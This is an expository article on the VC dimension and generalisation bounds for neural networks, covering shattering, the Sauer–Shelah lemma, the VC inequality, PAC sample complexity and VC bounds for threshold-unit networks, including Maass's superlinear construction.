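# The VC dimension of neural networks and what it says about generalisation

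## What the VC dimension is and how it links training error to test error

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the idea in the 1960s while working on a question in probability theory, and it became a standard measure of capacity in machine learning theory. It is useful for studying neural networks because, when a network's VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, the network's error on new data is unlikely to be far above its error on the training data, whatever the source of the data or the method of training.

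A neural network is a function built from many simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function called the activation function. The wiring between the units, called the architecture, stays the same while training adjusts the weights. An architecture with $W$ adjustable weights defines a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and the VC dimension is a property of this family. The single network that training produces, treated as a class with one member, always has VC dimension zero.

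### Training error and test error

In binary classification, every input has one of two labels. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) uses the example of recognising trees, where the input is a list of the 256 pixel values in a 16 by 16 image, and the label is $+1$ if the image contains a tree and $-1$ if it does not. A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Its training error is the fraction of the $m$ training examples that it mislabels, and its test error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. The training error is easy to count, but the test error depends on the unknown probability distribution that the examples come from. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

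If a single classifier is chosen before anyone has looked at the data, its training error on $m$ examples is an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the training error differs from the test error by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 examples, the two errors differ by at most about 0.04 with 95% confidence.

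This argument fails for a trained classifier, because the training method picks the classifier to suit the examples. The same data are then used both to choose the classifier and to measure its error. Burges compares a learner with too much capacity to a botanist with a photographic memory, who decides that a new tree is not a tree because its leaf count matches none she has seen before. She makes no mistakes on the trees she has memorised, but that doesn't show she can recognise a new one.

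The way out is to ask for more: the gap should be small for every classifier that training could have picked, all at once. The set of all classifiers that a fixed architecture can compute as its weights vary is its hypothesis class, $H$. If $H$ has finitely many members, it is enough to add up their separate probabilities of failure, a step known as the union bound. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, derives the result: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ has training and test errors that differ by at most

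$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. For a class of a million classifiers, again with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, it rises from 0.04 to 0.09. But a network with real-valued weights has infinitely many possible settings, so the formula gives no finite bound.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

An infinite class $H$ can behave like a finite one on a finite set of inputs. There are only $2^m$ ways to label $m$ inputs with two labels, so the classifiers in $H$ fall into at most $2^m$ groups, with those in each group agreeing on all $m$ inputs. The growth function $G(m)$ is the largest number of labelings that $H$ can produce on any set of $m$ inputs. $H$ shatters a set of $m$ inputs if it produces all $2^m$ labelings of that set. The VC dimension, $d$, is the size of the largest set that $H$ shatters,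 and it is infinite if $H$ shatters arbitrarily large sets.

To prove that the VC dimension $d$ is at least 5, it is enough to find one set of five inputs that the class shatters, meaning that it produces all 32 labelings of them. Proving that $d$ is below 5 requires showing that the class shatters no set of five inputs. Lower bounds on the VC dimension therefore tend to come from constructing specific inputs and weights, while upper bounds come from counting the labelings the class can produce.

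Straight lines in the plane make the usual example. The class consists of all classifiers that give one label on one side of a line and the other label on the other side. Take three points at the corners of a triangle. Of the eight labelings, two give all three points the same label, and a line that passes the triangle by produces these. The other six single out one corner, and a line can cut off any corner. So lines shatter these three points. (Three points in a row would not do, because no line separates the middle one from the outer two.)

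Four points, no three of them on a line, can be arranged in two ways. If they form the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all three. Each arrangement rules out two labelings, since either group can be labeled $+1$ and the other $-1$, and lines produce the remaining 14 of the 16. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is thus 3, and Burges proves the general result that flat boundaries in $n$-dimensional space have VC dimension $n+1$.

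The VC dimension does not always equal the number of parameters, although both are 3 for a line in the plane. Burges credits a counterexample to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. It uses the classifiers on the real line that output the sign of $\sin(\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ is the only parameter. For any $m$, this class shatters the points $0.1, 0.01, 0.001, \ldots, 10^{-m}$. Any desired labeling can be produced by starting with $\alpha = \pi$ and adding $10^i\pi$ for every point $10^{-i}$ that should get the label $-1$. At the point $10^{-i}$, the added term contributes exactly half a turn and flips the sign of the sine. Terms for smaller points contribute whole turns, which leave the sign unchanged, and terms for larger points contribute too little to change it. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter. Yet it cannot shatter the four equally spaced points 1, 2, 3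 and 4, because it cannot produce the labeling $+,+,-,+$. Up to whole turns, the first three labels force $\alpha$ to lie between $\pi/3$ and $\pi/2$. Then $4\alpha$ lies between $4\pi/3$ and $2\pi$, where the sine is negative. This failure does not lower the VC dimension, which requires only one shattered set of each size.

### From exponential to polynomial growth

Up to $m = d$ the growth function equals $2^m$. What happens beyond $d$ is the subject of the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which bears the names of Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah. If a class has VC dimension $d$, then for every $m \ge d \ge 1$

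$$G(m) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The proof removes one input at a time. Given $m$ inputs, suppose that $a$ labelings of the first $m-1$ extend to the last input in only one way within the class, and $b$ extend in both ways. The total number of labelings of all $m$ inputs is then $a + 2b$, or $(a+b) + b$. Here $a+b$ is the number of labelings of $m-1$ inputs by a class of VC dimension at most $d$, so the bound for dimension $d$ applies to it. The $b$ labelings cannot shatter any $d$ of the $m-1$ inputs, because each of them extends to the last input with both labels, and those $d$ inputs plus the last one would form a shattered set of size $d+1$. So the bound for dimension $d-1$ applies to $b$. Adding the two bounds gives the sum above, by Pascal's rule.

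For lines in the plane an exact count is available for comparison, with points in general position:

| Points $m$ | All labelings $2^m$ | Produced by lines | Sum in the lemma, $d=3$ | $(em/3)^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 176 | 744 |
| 100 | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 9,902 | 166,751 | about 744,000 |

The simple form on the right is loose for small $m$ (at four points it exceeds the number of possible labelings), but it grows with $m$ in the right way.

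Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved a slightly weaker version, with exponent $d+1$ in place of $d$. They had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968. The logarithm of $G(m)$ either equals $m\ln 2$ for every $m$ or eventually stays below $d(\ln(m/d)+1)$, so it can never grow at an intermediate rate such as $\sqrt{m}$.

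This matters because the union bound is looser when the logarithm of the number of labelings, divided by $m$, is larger. If the class keeps producing all $2^m$ labelings, this ratio is $\ln 2$ for every $m$, so more data never reduce it. If $d$ is finite, the ratio is about $d\ln(m/d)/m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

### The proof of the VC inequality

Two classifiers that agree on all the training inputs can have very different test errors, so we can't simply replace $|H|$ with $G(m)$ in the finite-class formula. In their proof, Vapnik and Chervonenkis first replace the test error with a quantity that depends on finitely many inputs.

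We call a sample bad if some classifier in the class has a training error more than $\varepsilon$ away from its test error. We can compare the training sample with an imaginary second sample of $m$ examples from the same source, often called the ghost sample because nobody collects it. Suppose the training sample is bad because of a classifier $h$. The choice of $h$ depends only on the training sample, so the ghost sample is fresh data for $h$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error of $h$ on the ghost sample is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its test error with probability at least one half, provided $m \ge 2/\varepsilon^2$. When that happens, the errors of $h$ on the two samples differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. Hence the probability of a bad sample is at most twice the probability that some classifier has errors on the two samples that differ by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. This comparison involves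 only the $2m$ examples, not the unknown distribution.

The next step is to pair each training example with the corresponding ghost example and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. All $2m$ examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the swaps don't change any probabilities. We can therefore fix the examples and treat only the coin tosses as random. (Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all $(2m)!$ orderings; Zhao presents the shorter version with coins.) For a single classifier, a pair contributes nothing to the difference between the two samples' error rates if the classifier gets both members right or both wrong. Every other pair contributes $+1/m$ or $-1/m$, depending on the coin. The sum of these contributions is rarely far from zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its absolute value reaches $\varepsilon/2$ is at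 most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$.

The union bound finishes the job. With the $2m$ examples held still, classifiers that label them alike make the same mistakes on them, and so count as one case. There are at most $G(2m)$ cases. Multiplying by that number, and by the factor of two from the ghost sample, gives the theorem of 1971:

$$P(\text{bad sample}) \;\le\; 4\,G(2m)\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

### The inequality with constants

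To turn this into a bound on the gap, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, insert the Sauer–Shelah lemma for $G(2m)$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. The result has a factor of 8 under the square root. A sharper version without that factor, which Burges takes from Vapnik's 1995 book, is the one that the name "VC inequality" will stand for from here on. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

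$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{d\left(\ln\frac{2m}{d}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{m}}.$$

A linear classifier with ten inputs has $d = 11$. With 1,000 training examples and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the numerator is $11 \times 6.20 + 4.38$, or about 72.6, and the bound on the gap is 0.27. A classifier that mislabels 5% of its training examples then has a test error of at most 32%. With 10,000 examples the bound falls to 0.10. (The 1971 constants would give 0.76 and 0.28.) Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% with 1,000 examples only increases the bound from 0.27 to 0.29, because the bound depends almost entirely on the ratio of $d$ to $m$.

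That ratio also determines when the bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it reaches 1 and excludes nothing. Burges calculates that with 10,000 examples this happens once $d$ exceeds about $0.37m$. A class therefore needs close to three examples per unit of VC dimension for the bound to exclude anything, and trained networks often have far fewer.

Burges also tried to violate the inequality with a classifier he called a notebook classifier. It stores the labels of the first $d$ training examples and gives every other input the same label. If the two labels are equally common and unpredictable, its test error is one half. The gap between its training and test error is $d/(2m)$, because it does better than chance only on the stored examples. For $d = 11$ and $m = 1{,}000$ the gap is 0.0055, far below the limit of 0.27.

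### What the inequality assumes

The bound requires the training examples to be independent of one another and to come from the same distribution as the test examples. Successive frames of one video are not independent, and a network trained on one hospital's scans has no guarantee at another hospital. The output must be binary, with every mistake counting the same. The class must not depend on the data. A researcher who tries twenty architectures on one training set and keeps the best has in effect used the union of twenty classes, so the bound has to cover that union. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also make the technical assumption that the events in their proof have well-defined probabilities.

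The inequality leaves a surprising amount open. The data can follow any distribution, and identical inputs can have different labels. Every classifier in the class can be poor. The training method, its starting point and the number of steps don't matter either, because the inequality holds for all classifiers in the class at once, including whichever one training returns.

A bound that holds for every distribution must hold for the worst one, so it cannot be tighter when the data have a simple structure or the training method favours simple solutions. A large $d$ therefore does not prove that a model will generalise poorly. Burges gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each input the label of the closest training example. It fits any training set in which identical inputs have the same label, so its VC dimension is infinite, yet it often works well.

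### How many examples learning needs

The same theory also gives the sample complexity, which is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner must reach an error within $\varepsilon$ of the target with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every distribution. Some finite number of examples is enough for this if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) gives a parallel result for minimising training error, which converges to the best classifier in the class under every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

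To see why a finite VC dimension is necessary for learning, suppose the class shatters a very large set and the inputs are drawn uniformly from it. The labels can then be arbitrary bits. A learner that has seen half of the inputs with their labels cannot infer the remaining labels, because every way of completing them matches some classifier in the class.

The numbers depend heavily on whether the class contains a perfect classifier. If it does, the learner can insist on zero training error, and a bad classifier has a hard time surviving: one with test error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, collects the classical bounds for this case. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed in 1989 that any learner needs at least

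$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

examples, for $\varepsilon$ below one half. With fewer, the chance that the sample misses a region of probability $\varepsilon$ altogether exceeds $\delta$. In the same year Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant added a lower bound of

$$\frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon}$$

for $\varepsilon$ up to $1/8$ and $\delta$ up to $1/100$. Arguments of this kind put most of the probability on one point of a shattered set and spread a small multiple of $\varepsilon$ over the others, so that a learner has to wait a long time to see enough of them. The constants are small. For $d = 11$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the two bounds come to about 41 and 3 examples, and the weight of these results lies in how they grow.

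On the other side, Blumer and colleagues and Vapnik had shown that any method that fits the training data perfectly succeeds with order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. That left a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ between the lower and upper bounds for decades. Hanneke removed it, building on work by Hans Simon, and so fixed the optimal rate:

$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

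The algorithm trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. It sets aside three blocks of examples and calls itself three times on the remainder, adding a different pair of blocks to the training data each time. Each call's classifiers are therefore not trained on one of the blocks, which the classifiers from the other two calls fit perfectly. The majority vote is wrong only when many classifiers make the same mistake, and two classifiers from different calls rarely do. If one errs often, the block it was not trained on contains many of the inputs on which it errs, and the other has learned the correct labels there.

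The vote may lie outside the class, as *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) points out. For example, a majority vote of linear classifiers is usually not linear. Practitioners also don't need the elaborate recursion, because Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging reaches the optimal rate too. Bagging, a common method that Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. A logarithmic number of resamples is enough to reach the optimal rate.

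Without a perfect classifier in the class, the learner can only aim to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, and the price rises from $1/\varepsilon$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The VC inequality by itself gives a sample complexity of order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. A refinement called chaining, which compares similar classifiers with each other in finer and finer stages and so avoids paying for each one separately, removes the logarithm. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the state of knowledge: simple minimisation of training error succeeds with order

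$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, and for every $d$ there are classes that need this many. Leaving constants aside, $d = 11$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ mean about a thousand examples with a perfect classifier in the class and about a hundred thousand without.

Removing the noise from the labels does not, in general, bring back the rate of $1/\varepsilon$. Ben-David and Urner showed in 2014 that the classes that need order $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples with noisy labels still need them when the labels follow a fixed rule that may lie outside the class. Classes in which any two classifiers disagree on at most $K$ inputs are an exception. For these, Ben-David and colleagues obtain a rate proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, with a factor that grows like $K^{1/3}$, by a method that partly memorises the training data. The exception is of little help for lines in the plane or networks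 on real-valued inputs, because two different lines disagree on infinitely many points, and two different networks usually do too.

### Choosing among classes of different size

A richer class fits the training data better but has a larger bound on its gap. Structural risk minimisation, Vapnik's method for striking the balance, starts from a nested series of classes with increasing VC dimension. One trains a classifier in each class, adds the VC bound for that class to the training error, and keeps the classifier with the smallest sum. Suppose that with 10,000 examples a class with $d = 11$ reaches a training error of 0.12, and a larger class with $d = 50$ reaches 0.05. The bounds on the gap are 0.10 and 0.19. The sums are 0.22 and 0.24, so the method keeps the smaller class, despite its higher training error. (For the guarantee to cover the final choice, $\delta$ has to be shared out among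 the classes, which changes these figures very little.)

For this purpose, the bound only needs to rank the classes in roughly the right order, even if its values are inaccurate. Burges acknowledged in 1998 that where the bound is not tight, only experiment can show whether it ranks them that way.

### Real-valued outputs

Many networks output a number, so the definition of shattering needs adjusting for them. The most common adjustment is David Pollard's pseudodimension. A class of real-valued functions pseudo-shatters the inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_m$ if there are thresholds $r_1,\ldots,r_m$ such that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function $f$ in the class has values $f(x_i)$ above or below $r_i$ in that pattern. The pseudodimension is the size of the largest set that the class pseudo-shatters. Equivalently, it is the VC dimension of the classifiers that take a pair $(x, r)$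 as input and output whether $f(x)$ exceeds $r$, with one classifier for each $f$ in the class. When the functions take values between 0 and 1, a uniform bound of the same form as before holds for their averages, with the pseudodimension in place of $d$ and different constants.

Authors define the VC dimension of real-valued functions differently. Vapnik uses one threshold for all inputs, while the pseudodimension allows a separate threshold for each. The difference between the two can be infinite, as it is for the class of all increasing functions on the real line. With a shared threshold, such a function is below it up to some point and above it from there on, so the dimension is 1. With separate thresholds that increase with the inputs, the function can pass just above or just below each one in any combination, so the pseudodimension is infinite. A third variant, the fat-shattering dimension,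 requires the function to clear each threshold by a margin $\gamma$, and Zhao uses it for bounds that depend on the size of the weights.

### Weights with finitely many bits

To shatter $d$ inputs a class needs at least $2^d$ different members. For a finite class this gives

$$d \le \log_2 |H|.$$

A computer stores each weight in some number of bits, $b$. A network with $W$ weights then has at most $2^{bW}$ settings, and

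$$d \le bW.$$

A network with $W$ 32-bit weights has VC dimension at most $32W$. This bound holds for any activation function and wiring, even where real-valued weights would make the VC dimension infinite. The sine classifier, for example, can encode any number of labels in the digits of a real-valued $\alpha$, but its VC dimension is at most 32 when $\alpha$ has 32 bits.

For well-behaved classes the bound can be loose. The linear classifier with ten inputs has 11 weights, counting the constant term, so 32-bit storage gives $d \le 352$, while the true value is 11. Counting settings is still more useful than this comparison suggests, because a finite class also has the simpler formula based on $|H|$, which doesn't use the VC dimension. With $|H| = 2^{352}$ and 95% confidence, that formula bounds the gap at 0.35 for 1,000 examples and 0.11 for 10,000, while the VC inequality with $d = 11$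 gives 0.27 and 0.10. Beyond roughly 105,000 examples the simpler formula gives the smaller bound, because its numerator stays constant while that of the VC inequality grows with $\ln m$.

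## Networks of threshold units

A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its $n$ inputs reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 if it doesn't. Counting the threshold, it has $n+1$ adjustable parameters, and on its own it is a linear classifier. This section is about feedforward networks of such units, in which signals never travel in a loop. (Loops bring in the length of the input sequence, which matters for recurrent networks.)

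### A single unit

A single threshold unit is a linear classifier, so its VC dimension in $n$-dimensional space is $n+1$. Maass, in *Perspectives of Current Research about the Complexity of Learning on Neural Nets*, credits this result to Wenocur and Dudley and gives a short proof.

To show that the VC dimension is at least $n+1$, take the origin and the $n$ points with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in all others. Given any labeling of these points, set $\theta = 0$ if the origin should get the label 1, and $\theta = 1$ if it should get 0. Set the $i$-th weight to $1$ if the $i$-th of the other points should get the label 1, and to $-1$ otherwise. The weighted sum is 0 at the origin and equals the $i$-th weight at the $i$-th point, so the unit gives every point its assigned label.

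To show that it is at most $n+1$, take any $n+2$ points $x_1,\ldots,x_{n+2}$. There are numbers $a_1,\ldots,a_{n+2}$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i a_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i a_i x_i = 0,$$

because these are $n+1$ linear equations in $n+2$ unknowns. Some of the $a_i$ are positive and some are negative. Suppose a unit with weights $w$ outputs 1 wherever $a_i$ is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Then $a_i(w\cdot x_i-\theta)$ is at least zero at the positive points and strictly above zero at the negative ones, so the sum over all points is positive. But the two equations make that sum zero. No unit can therefore produce this labeling. (Maass uses Radon's theorem here, which is the same fact in geometric form. For four points in the plane, it yields the crossing diagonals and the point inside a triangle.)

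The result also holds when the inputs are restricted to 0s and 1s, or the weights to whole numbers. *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 1999) extends it to units that threshold a weighted sum of $k$ fixed, linearly independent functions of the input, which have VC dimension $k$. For example, a unit that thresholds a quadratic polynomial in $n$ inputs has VC dimension $(n+1)(n+2)/2$.

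### Cover's count

For a single unit we can also find the exact number of labelings. Thomas Cover's function counting theorem of 1965 gives it for $m$ points in general position, meaning here that no $n+1$ of them lie on one hyperplane:

$$C(m,n) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

With $n=2$ it gives the exact counts for lines in the plane.

The proof looks at the space of parameters instead of the space of inputs. Each setting of the weights and threshold is a point in a space of $n+1$ dimensions. An input $x$ cuts that space in two along the hyperplane $w\cdot x=\theta$: on one side the unit outputs 1 for $x$, on the other it outputs 0. So $m$ inputs make $m$ cuts, and each resulting region corresponds to one labeling. Now add another input. The new cut splits exactly those regions that it passes through, and to count them we can count the pieces into which the old cuts divide the new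 hyperplane. That is the same problem with one dimension fewer, so

$$C(m+1,n) = C(m,n) + C(m,n-1),$$

and the formula follows by Pascal's rule. Points in special positions can only give fewer labelings. Anthony and Bartlett trace the argument to Ludwig Schläfli, who counted such regions in the nineteenth century.

Dividing by $2^m$ gives the fraction of all labelings that the unit can produce, which equals the probability that $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $n$ heads. A unit with 784 inputs, enough for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, has VC dimension 785. At 786 points in general position, it misses two labelings out of $2^{786}$. It still produces about 96% of the labelings of 1,500 points, exactly half at 1,570, and about 4% at 1,640. The lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give the corresponding normal approximation for large $n$. So a unit can fit random labels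 on almost two points per parameter, although its VC dimension is only one per parameter, because a single missed labeling is enough to count as a failure in the definition of VC dimension.

### An upper bound for a whole network

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, bounded the VC dimension of any feedforward network of threshold units. Cover had obtained a bound of the same order in the 1960s.

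Let the network have $U \ge 2$ units and $W$ parameters, with $d_i$ of them belonging to unit $i$. Number the units so that each receives signals only from the network's inputs and from units with lower numbers, and fix $m$ inputs to the network, with $m \ge W$. The first unit has VC dimension $d_1$, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it can label the $m$ inputs in at most $(em/d_1)^{d_1}$ ways. Choose one of them. If the second unit receives the first unit's output, the values that reach it are now fixed too: it sees $m$ particular points and can label them in at most $(em/d_2)^{d_2}$ ways. Continuing through all the units gives

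$$G(m) \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{U}\left(\frac{em}{d_i}\right)^{d_i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{eUm}{W}\right)^{W}.$$

The second inequality holds because the $d_i$ add up to $W$ and the product is largest when they are all equal.

A shattered set of $m$ inputs requires $G(m)=2^m$. At $m = 2W\log_2(eU)$, the right-hand side above is $(2eU\log_2(eU))^W$, while $2^m$ is $(eU)^{2W}$. The second number is larger whenever $2\log_2(eU) < eU$, which is true for all $U\ge 2$. The network therefore cannot shatter that many inputs, and

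$$d \;\le\; 2W\log_2(eU).$$

The step from one unit to the next depends on every unit having only two possible outputs. On $m$ inputs, a threshold unit has finitely many output patterns, so the next unit can receive only finitely many sets of points, and we can multiply the counts. A unit with a continuous output has infinitely many patterns on the same $m$ inputs, which makes the product infinite from the first step. Baum and Haussler prove the bound on $G(m)$ for any units with two-valued outputs, including units that threshold a polynomial, with the sum of the units' separate VC dimensions in place of $W$. The network's inputs can be any real numbers.

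Consider a network with 784 inputs, 300 hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) and one output unit. Each hidden unit has 785 parameters and the output unit has 301, so $W = 235{,}801$ and $U = 301$. The bound is

$$2\times 235{,}801\times\log_2(301e) \approx 4.6\text{ million},$$

or about 19 per parameter. Part of this comes from the convenient closed form: solving $(eUm/W)^W = 2^m$ numerically brings it down to about 3.2 million. For comparison, counting the settings of 32-bit weights gives 7.5 million, and 16-bit weights give 3.8 million.

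With $d = 4.6$ million, the VC inequality is vacuous for fewer than about 12 million training examples. Putting the bound on $G(2m)$ directly into the inequality, without using the VC dimension, lowers this figure to roughly 2.3 million, which is still about ten examples per weight.

### Baum and Haussler's rule for the number of examples

Baum and Haussler wanted to tell people who train networks how many examples they need. Their rule is for a network that already fits its training data fairly well. Choose a target error $\varepsilon$ of at most one half, and suppose that the number of training examples satisfies

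$$m \;\ge\; \frac{32W}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{32U}{\varepsilon}.$$

If training finds weights that misclassify at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of these examples, then with confidence at least $1-8e^{-1.5W}$ the network misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same distribution.

The training error thus has to be at most half the error that is acceptable on new data. This condition is why the rule has $1/\varepsilon$ where the VC inequality leads to $1/\varepsilon^2$. A classifier whose test error exceeds $\varepsilon$ is unlikely to have a training error of $\varepsilon/2$ or less, and this probability shrinks like $e^{-\varepsilon m/16}$. Baum and Haussler take this from a theorem of Vapnik about relative deviations. The rule allows noisy labels and doesn't require a perfect classifier to exist, but it gives no guarantee if the noise keeps the training error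 above $\varepsilon/2$. It also doesn't help with finding the weights, which is itself a hard problem. Maass's survey cites a proof by Blum and Rivest that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can always fit the data with even a three-unit network.

For the network with 300 hidden units and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rule requires about 870 million examples and a training error of at most 5%. Baum and Haussler call the constant 32 an overestimate and say they made no serious attempt to reduce it. Dropping the constants and the logarithm leaves $W/\varepsilon$ examples. For 90% accuracy, that is ten per weight, or 2.4 million for this network. Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb in 1987, and Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well in practice. Their theorem supports a sample size that grows roughly in proportion to $W/\varepsilon$,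 but it doesn't show that $W/\varepsilon$ examples are enough.

They also considered training methods that set many of the weights to zero. If at most $E$ of the network's $E'$ connections end up with nonzero weights, the rule holds with $W$ counting only the remaining parameters and an extra factor of $E'$ inside the logarithm. This factor accounts for the choice of which connections to keep, so an unused connection still raises the number of examples required, but far less than a used one. If training leaves 10,000 parameters in our network, including all 301 thresholds, the requirement drops from 870 million examples to about 76 million.

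Baum and Haussler also used the general lower bound $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ on sample complexity to prove that a minimum number of examples is necessary. For our network with $\varepsilon=0.1$, any learning method that uses fewer than about 73,500 examples has at least a 1% chance of ending with an error above 10% on some distribution, even though a perfect setting of the weights exists. Most of the gap between 73,500 and 870 million comes from the constants, but some comes from the logarithm, and Baum and Haussler didn't know whether that logarithm was necessary.

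### Lower bounds proportional to the number of weights

To apply that lower bound, they needed a large set of inputs that the network shatters. They used a construction that Baum had published in 1988, in which a network with $n$ real inputs and one hidden layer of $2j$ units shatters any $2jn$ points in general position.

In any labeling, the rarer label belongs to at most $jn$ points, which can be divided into $j$ groups of at most $n$. For each group, some hyperplane passes through all its points and none of the others. Two hidden units with boundaries just on either side of this hyperplane enclose it in a thin slab. Their signs can be chosen so that both output 1 inside the slab and exactly one does outside. The total over all hidden units is then $j+1$ at the points with the rarer label and $j$ at the rest, so the output unit can separate the two. If the rarer label is 0, the output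 unit gives 0 for the larger total and 1 for the smaller.

The VC dimension of our network is therefore at least 235,200, just below the number of weights. The construction works for every set of points in general position, which is more than the VC dimension requires. *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations* (2020) traces the study of this stronger property, called memory capacity, back to Baum and Cover, and notes that the VC dimension is an upper bound on it.

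Boolean inputs need a different argument, because points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 are often not in general position. Anthony and Bartlett present one showing that the VC dimension is at least $nk+1$ for $k$ hidden units, provided $k$ is not exponentially large in $n$. Each hidden unit has its own corner of the $n$-dimensional cube and a boundary through the $n$ neighbouring corners. Tilting the boundary slightly can put each neighbour on either side, and the chosen corners are far enough apart that the units don't interfere with each other. Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, proved that the VC dimension is at least linear in the number of weights for every network with one hidden layer and real inputs, and for some fully connected networks with two hidden layers.

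### How a network can shatter more points than it has weights

Many researchers expected the true upper bound to be proportional to $W$ as well, because a single unit has VC dimension equal to its number of parameters. It seemed unlikely that joining units could give more than the sum of their VC dimensions.

The proof of the upper bound suggests how the VC dimension might exceed $W$ by a logarithmic factor. A hidden unit with 785 parameters can't shatter 786 points, but the number of labelings it can produce keeps growing as points are added. By Cover's formula, it can label a million points in about $2^{9{,}200}$ ways, or nearly 12 bits of choice per parameter. This would work if the rest of the network could turn those choices into arbitrary labels.

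Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, built a network that does this. Let $k$ be a power of 2. Each input specifies a row $p$ and a column $q$ of a $k \times k$ table, and a position $b$ between 1 and $\log_2 k$. The network receives each of these three values as a block of 0s with a single 1 marking the value. There are $k^2\log_2 k$ such inputs, and the network must be able to produce every possible labelling of them.

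For a fixed row and column, the $\log_2 k$ labels form a binary number between 0 and $k-1$. A labeling is therefore a table of $k^2$ numbers, and the network has to look up a number and output one of its bits. A weight that can be any whole number from 1 to $k$ can store one entry of the table, but the entry is hard to read because a threshold unit can only compare sums and can't pick out a binary digit of a weight.

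Maass's solution is to store the row in which each number appears, rather than the number in each row. Suppose first that no column contains the same number twice. For each number $i$ and column $q$, let the weight $w_{i,q}$ be the row in which $i$ appears. The first layer has two units for each $i$, one that outputs 1 if $p \ge w_{i,q}$ and one that outputs 1 if $p \le w_{i,q}$. The single 1 in the column block selects the right weight from each unit's list. Both units output 1 if $i$ is the number in row $p$, and exactly one does otherwise. To find bit $b$ of the entry, a unit in the second layer adds up the outputs for the $k/2$ numbers whose bit $b$ is 1. The total is $k/2+1$ if the entry is one of these numbers and $k/2$ if it is not.

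For example, if $k=4$ and a column reads 2, 0, 3, 1 from top to bottom, the stored weights for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are the rows 2, 4, 1 and 3. The first bit of the entry in row 4 depends on the numbers whose first bit is 1. These are 2 and 3, stored as rows 1 and 3. Row 4 matches neither, so each pair contributes 1, the total is 2, and the bit is 0. The second bit depends on the numbers 1 and 3, stored as rows 4 and 3. Row 4 matches the first of these, so the total is 3 and the bit is 1. The two bits give 01 in binary, which is 1, the correct entry.

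Columns with repeated numbers need one more step. Maass splits the table into an upper and a lower half and writes each half as the bitwise exclusive-or of two tables without repeats, so the network stores four tables instead of one. The third block of inputs selects the bit, and the output unit outputs it.

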